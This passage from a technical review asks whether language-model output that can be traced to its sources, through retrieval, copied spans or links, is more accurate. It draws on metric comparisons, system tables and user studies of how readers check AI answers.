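Whichever method produces the link, someone still has to check whether the source supports the claim. Developers often use automatic scores for this. Some scores are based on shared words or similar meaning, and others on models trained to judge whether one text implies another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight such scores with human judgements of generated answers.

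The table gives results for some of them on short factual claims (the AttributedQA dataset) and long answers (LFQA). Each number is the probability that a supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one, so 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Automatic score | Short claims | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore (similarity of words in context) | 0.69 | 0.91 |
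| General model trained to judge implication | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| MiniCheck (trained to check claims against sources) | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The general implication model was the best of the eight on short claims but close to chance on one set of long answers. It did best on another set of long answers, scoring 0.80, so length alone doesn't explain the failure. MiniCheck was the safest single choice, but it still averaged 0.044 below the best score for each dataset. Choosing whichever measure had done best on the other datasets was worse, averaging 0.172 below the best score.

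Using a language model as the judge avoided the worst failures, but it cost about 100 times as much and wasn't always the most accurate. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend testing a measure on the kind of text it will be used for. This matters particularly for systems that copy, because a score based on shared words tends to favour copied text even when the surrounding sentence has changed its meaning. Ding and colleagues didn't test sentences assembled from copied phrases, so a developer would need human judgements of such sentences before relying on any of these scores.

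## Whether traceable text is more accurate

The table compares the main systems. Retrieved text can enter a model through its input, its inner layers or its choice of output.

| System | Where retrieval enters | Unit traced | Share of output traced | Running cost | Test of factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | Input | Passage, or the position of a short answer | Short answers only | 8.4 questions per second | Short-answer questions |
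| RETRO | Inner layers | List of chunks for every 64 tokens | No individual words | 93-terabyte index for the largest corpus | Short-answer questions, and free text with a small gain |
| kNN-LM | Output | Weighted list of positions for each token | Part of a token's probability | About 14 times slower than the model alone | Questions, with little or no gain |
| DensePhrases | Output | Phrase of up to 20 words | All | 20.6 questions per second | Short-answer questions |
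| Copy-Generator | Output | Phrase | Not reported | 1 to 4.4 times GPT-2's time | Multiple-choice questions, with conflicting results |
| CoG-2 | Output | Phrase of 2 to 10 words | Roughly 11% to 27% | 1.3 times GPT-2's time | Multiple-choice questions |
| NEST | Output | Token or longer span | 33% to 96% | 1.8 times as fast as the largest model alone | Biographies and questions |
| CopyPasteLLM | Input | Quotation, found by matching | 84% of tokens match a passage | A longer prompt | Agreement with the passages |
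| Copy-Paste Language Models | Output | One earlier token | About 9% of the probability in a small model | Not reported | Standard tests and questions |

The overheads were measured on different machines and tasks, so they are only a rough guide. NEST is the only system in the table with both a measured share of traced words and a factuality score for open-ended writing. Its most traceable version had a FActScore of just 39%.

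Traceable text could still be more accurate for several reasons. Retrieval can supply facts the model lacks, and copying can stop the model from garbling them. A reader or a program can check the source and catch an error, and a maintainer can correct the corpus so that the error doesn't come back.

Retrieval can supply a model with facts without anyone tracing its output to sources. Exact copying doesn't require a record of where the words came from either, although the system can easily keep one. Checking the output against a source does require a link to that source, but a separate program can add the link after the model has finished. Of these, only correcting a particular source document depends on knowing which source the output actually came from.

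### Supplying missing facts

How much retrieval helps depends on what the model already knows. Li and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat models the same questions with and without three Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The table shows how often the response contained an accepted answer.

| Question set | 7 billion parameters, alone | With passages | 70 billion parameters, alone | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
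| TriviaQA | 61.1% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 48.4% | 50.1% | 55.4% |
| HotpotQA | 30.6% | 44.1% | 39.5% | 52.5% |
| MedMCQA | 9.3% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.0% |

On TriviaQA, the passages added 8 points for the small model but only 1.5 for the large one, which could already answer most of the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, both models gained about 13 points.

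These models date from 2023. Current models contain much more knowledge, so retrieved passages probably add less on familiar facts, but training cannot cover events that happen after it ends. Retrieval can also lower accuracy, as it did on questions about common misconceptions, and a model that follows its passages closely will repeat falsehoods planted in them.

None of the gains in the table required a trace, because the models wrote freely from the passages.

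### Copying without garbling

A model can read the right passage and still write the wrong date. Copying the passage's text exactly prevents this kind of error, but the gain in accuracy depends on how often models make it.

Seo and colleagues found that when a web citation misrepresented its source, the page usually didn't contain the claim at all. Partial distortions, such as a lost qualifier, were much less common. Copying should help especially with claims missing from the source, because a system can't copy words that the page doesn't contain.

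*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested copying with a method called SymGen. The model works from a table of data and writes the name of a field, such as "visitor.city", where a value belongs. Software then inserts the value, such as "Portland". This prevents the model from misspelling the city, though it can still name the wrong field.

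In one experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries of famous scientists from supplied data, some of which the researchers had altered. The model then answered questions using only the obituaries, and the researchers compared its answers with the data. The answers matched exactly 71.8% of the time with SymGen and 69.1% with ordinary writing. When the prompt included two examples, the figures were 78.6% with SymGen and 79.3% with ordinary writing.

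Copying therefore made no consistent difference, perhaps because GPT-3.5 rarely miscopied short values from its prompt. The test is imperfect because an obituary also loses points for leaving out a fact. But its result agrees with the NEST experiment in which copying whole spans instead of single tokens left the FActScore unchanged.

### Checking the source

SymGen's links were much more accurate than links added later. A basketball score such as 30 can appear in several cells of a table, so a program that searches for matching values will often choose the wrong cell. In game summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such a program chose the right cell for 35% and 46% of values, respectively. SymGen's links were right more than 99% of the time.

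Accurate links don't guarantee that readers will catch errors. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check game summaries, half of them with links from the numbers to the table. The researchers had planted errors by pointing a reference to a different table cell with a similar value, so each wrong number was an exact copy of a real statistic. Readers with links worked faster and felt slightly more confident, but they found no more errors.

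Other researchers have tested different kinds of links:

- *Traceable Text* (2024) tested links between phrases in GPT-4's summaries of medical notes and passages in the notes. A language model added the links after writing each summary. Twenty people answered questions about the notes, some with summaries that contained errors.
- Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw three paragraphs found by word matching, and the third saw an AI's explanation.
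- *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with three web links.
- *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that connect parts of an answer to facts in the question. The model places the highlights itself. Sixty-three students judged answers to mathematics and reading questions.

The last column of the table shows how often people reached the right conclusion when the AI's text was wrong.

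| Comparison | Time | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SymGen links or no links | 20% less with links | No difference |
| Phrase links or no links | 1.8 or 2.9 minutes | 70% or 12.5% |
| Three paragraphs or the full article | 33 or 46 seconds | About 81% or 74% |
| Web links or no links | 1.4 or 0.9 minutes | 32% or 22% |
| Highlights or no highlights | 47 or 62 seconds | 55% or 72% |

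The percentages for the three paragraphs and the full article are estimates based on each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepted the AI's answers. The difference is too small to show that the paragraphs are better than the full article, but the paragraphs clearly saved time.

The medical summaries produced by far the largest improvement. The study was small, and its questions deliberately focused on places where the summary and the note disagreed. A typical note was also only about 300 words long and already on the reader's screen, so checking it took less work than following a link to a long web page.

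Highlights helped students accept correct answers, raising accuracy on those from 79% to 84%, but made them miss more of the wrong ones. By these figures, highlights improve a reader's overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about three-quarters of the time. Even then, they may do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences.

An AI's explanation seems to create even more unwarranted trust. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw an explanation took only 25 seconds per answer, but they accepted 86.5% of the answers when about 70% were correct. By the same estimate as in the table, they caught only about 40% of the wrong answers. The retrieved paragraphs presented evidence without recommending a decision, which may be why they didn't have this effect.

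In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Links also raised people's confidence in their final answers when the AI was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

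For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people screenshots of a chatbot's answer, some with source icons. The icons made no reliable difference to how accurate people thought the answer was. Participants couldn't open the sources, so the experiment didn't test the effect of checking them. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, only 14 said they always verified a chatbot's answers.

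More detailed links between text and its sources may make people more sceptical without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) compared an interface that linked individual claims to their evidence with a simpler one that showed the source text for a whole sentence. The 26 researchers in the study trusted the AI less with the detailed links, but they didn't edit its drafts differently.

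Quotations are quicker to check against their sources than paraphrases. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 answer questions mainly in quotations, then rewrite those answers more and more freely. Readers took up to three times as long to check the freer versions, and the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half. A paraphrase takes longer to check because it may have changed the source's meaning, while a quotation only has to be checked for context. But readers found the freer answers up to 200% more useful.

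### Correcting the corpus

A maintainer who replaces a whole corpus with a newer one, as researchers did with NPM's copy of Wikipedia, doesn't need a trace.

A trace helps a maintainer fix a reported error. If the system copied "1969" from a page about Harrison, the maintainer can correct that page. A list of the passages in the prompt leaves fewer pages to check, but the error may have come from the model's weights. Searching for matching text after the answer is generated could lead the maintainer to correct a page that had no influence on it.

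The correction may still not change the output, because another page may contain the same mistake or the model may have memorized it. REALM, for example, seems to have memorized the name of a former prime minister. DensePhrases is easier to correct because it can only return phrases from its index, although a maintainer may have to fix every copy of the mistake.

### Errors that survive exact copying

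Every output in the table below could come with a correct link to the words' source.

| Error | Source | Output | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False source | A fan page that dates Harrison's first solo album to 1969 | The album came out in 1969 | An independent source |
| Outdated source | A page from 2020 about the German government | Angela Merkel is the chancellor of Germany | The date of the page |
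| Another person | An article on the American swimmer George Harrison | Harrison won an Olympic gold medal in 1960, in a biography of the musician | The rest of the article |
| Lost condition | The drug is safe for adults who do not take blood thinners | The drug is safe for adults | The rest of the sentence |
| Joined spans | Two true statements about different albums | One false statement about a single album | A check of the whole new sentence |

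False and unsuitable sources are a problem for any system that searches the web. In Seo and colleagues' data, 29% of citations were to blogs and social media, 21% to company pages, and about 26% to official institutions and research combined. Most of the models cited unsuitable sources nearly twice as often on subjects such as health and money as on other subjects. Answers with more citations represented their sources more accurately, but also relied more often on unsuitable ones.

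A span about the wrong person or thing is easy to miss because short spans often don't name their subject. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "They deserve to know what they are eating", where "they" means consumers. Its method rewrites the selected words as a sentence that makes sense on its own, then looks for a source that supports it. A checker for copied text would also have to work out who the words referred to in the original document.

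Even a span that includes a name can be unclear. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a snippet from a police document that names John Smith as the reporting officer under the heading "Use of force details". Readers couldn't tell from the snippet whether he had used force.

Copying can drop a negation in the same way that it drops the condition in the table. If a source says "It is not true that the drug cures migraine", a system can copy the last four words exactly and reverse the meaning. Showing the full source sentence beside the copied span would expose both errors to anyone who reads it.

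Joined spans are harder to catch because each source can be completely accurate. Suppose the corpus contains these two passages:

- From an article on *Wonderwall Music*: "Harrison released his first solo album in November 1968."
- From an article on *All Things Must Pass*: "The triple album appeared in 1970, and it reached number one in the United States."

A system that copies the first sentence and the last clause of the second could write "Harrison released his first solo album in November 1968, and it reached number one in the United States." Both spans were true in their original contexts, but the new sentence is false because "it" now refers to *Wonderwall Music*, which did not reach number one, instead of *All Things Must Pass*. Checking each span separately would miss the error, since both match their sources exactly. A checker has to determine whether either article, or the two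 together, supports the whole sentence.

Li and colleagues print a NEST-generated biography of the singer Taral Hicks that seems to contain an error. In it, her debut album "peaked at No. 4" on a *Billboard* chart for singles. An album can't appear on a singles chart, so the position probably belonged to one of her songs.

### The case for tracing and the case against

Tracing is most likely to improve accuracy when the source is authoritative and somebody checks the output. A patient reading a summary of a medical note, a lawyer quoting a contract and an editor checking match statistics all mainly need to know whether the text matches its source. Copying keeps the wording intact, the link takes the reader to the right place, and a quotation is quicker to check than a paraphrase. Tracing may therefore improve accuracy even if the draft contains no fewer errors, because readers can find and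 correct more of them before anyone relies on the text. The large improvement with the medical summaries is the best evidence for this.

The case against copying text spans is that other methods can provide the same benefits. Putting passages in the prompt improved the accuracy of biographies more than NEST's copying did, without tracing any words to a source. The readers of the medical summaries used links that a model had added later. SymGen's nearly perfect links didn't help people find errors, and many people ignore links or take them as a sign of quality. The most striking gain from copying phrases, Cao and colleagues' result on OpenbookQA, may be due in large part to how the system scores answers.

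There is little evidence that traceability by itself makes a statement more likely to be true when nobody checks the source. Links to sources can clearly help when people do check them, but the improvement depends more on how readers use the links than on whether the system copied the words.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of copying would have one model answer each question twice from the same retrieved passages, once writing freely and once required to copy its factual statements from them. Judges who didn't know which method had produced each claim would then check it against reliable sources outside the corpus. None of the teams behind the systems in the first table reports such a test.

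Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin came close to testing whether traceable text is more accurate by comparing quoted and reworded answers based on the same source quotations. But they measured whether the citations supported the answers and assumed that the sources were reliable. The SymGen experiment generated obituaries from the same data with and without copying, but some of that data was deliberately false, so the scores measured agreement with the data rather than factual accuracy. The NEST experiment compared output with and without span copying, but its scores depended on Wikipedia, which was also the system's corpus.

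The new experiment should include passages that are false, outdated or about a different person with the same name. Otherwise, it would leave out many of the errors that exact copying can't prevent. It should also measure both the number and the percentage of true statements in each answer, since a system that copies might get a high percentage by writing less.

In a second stage, readers could correct the answers from both conditions, with links for half of the answers. If the copied answers were more accurate before correction, that would be evidence that copying prevents errors. If accuracy improved only after readers used the links, and improved just as much for the freely written answers, developers could get the same benefit by adding links to ordinary text.
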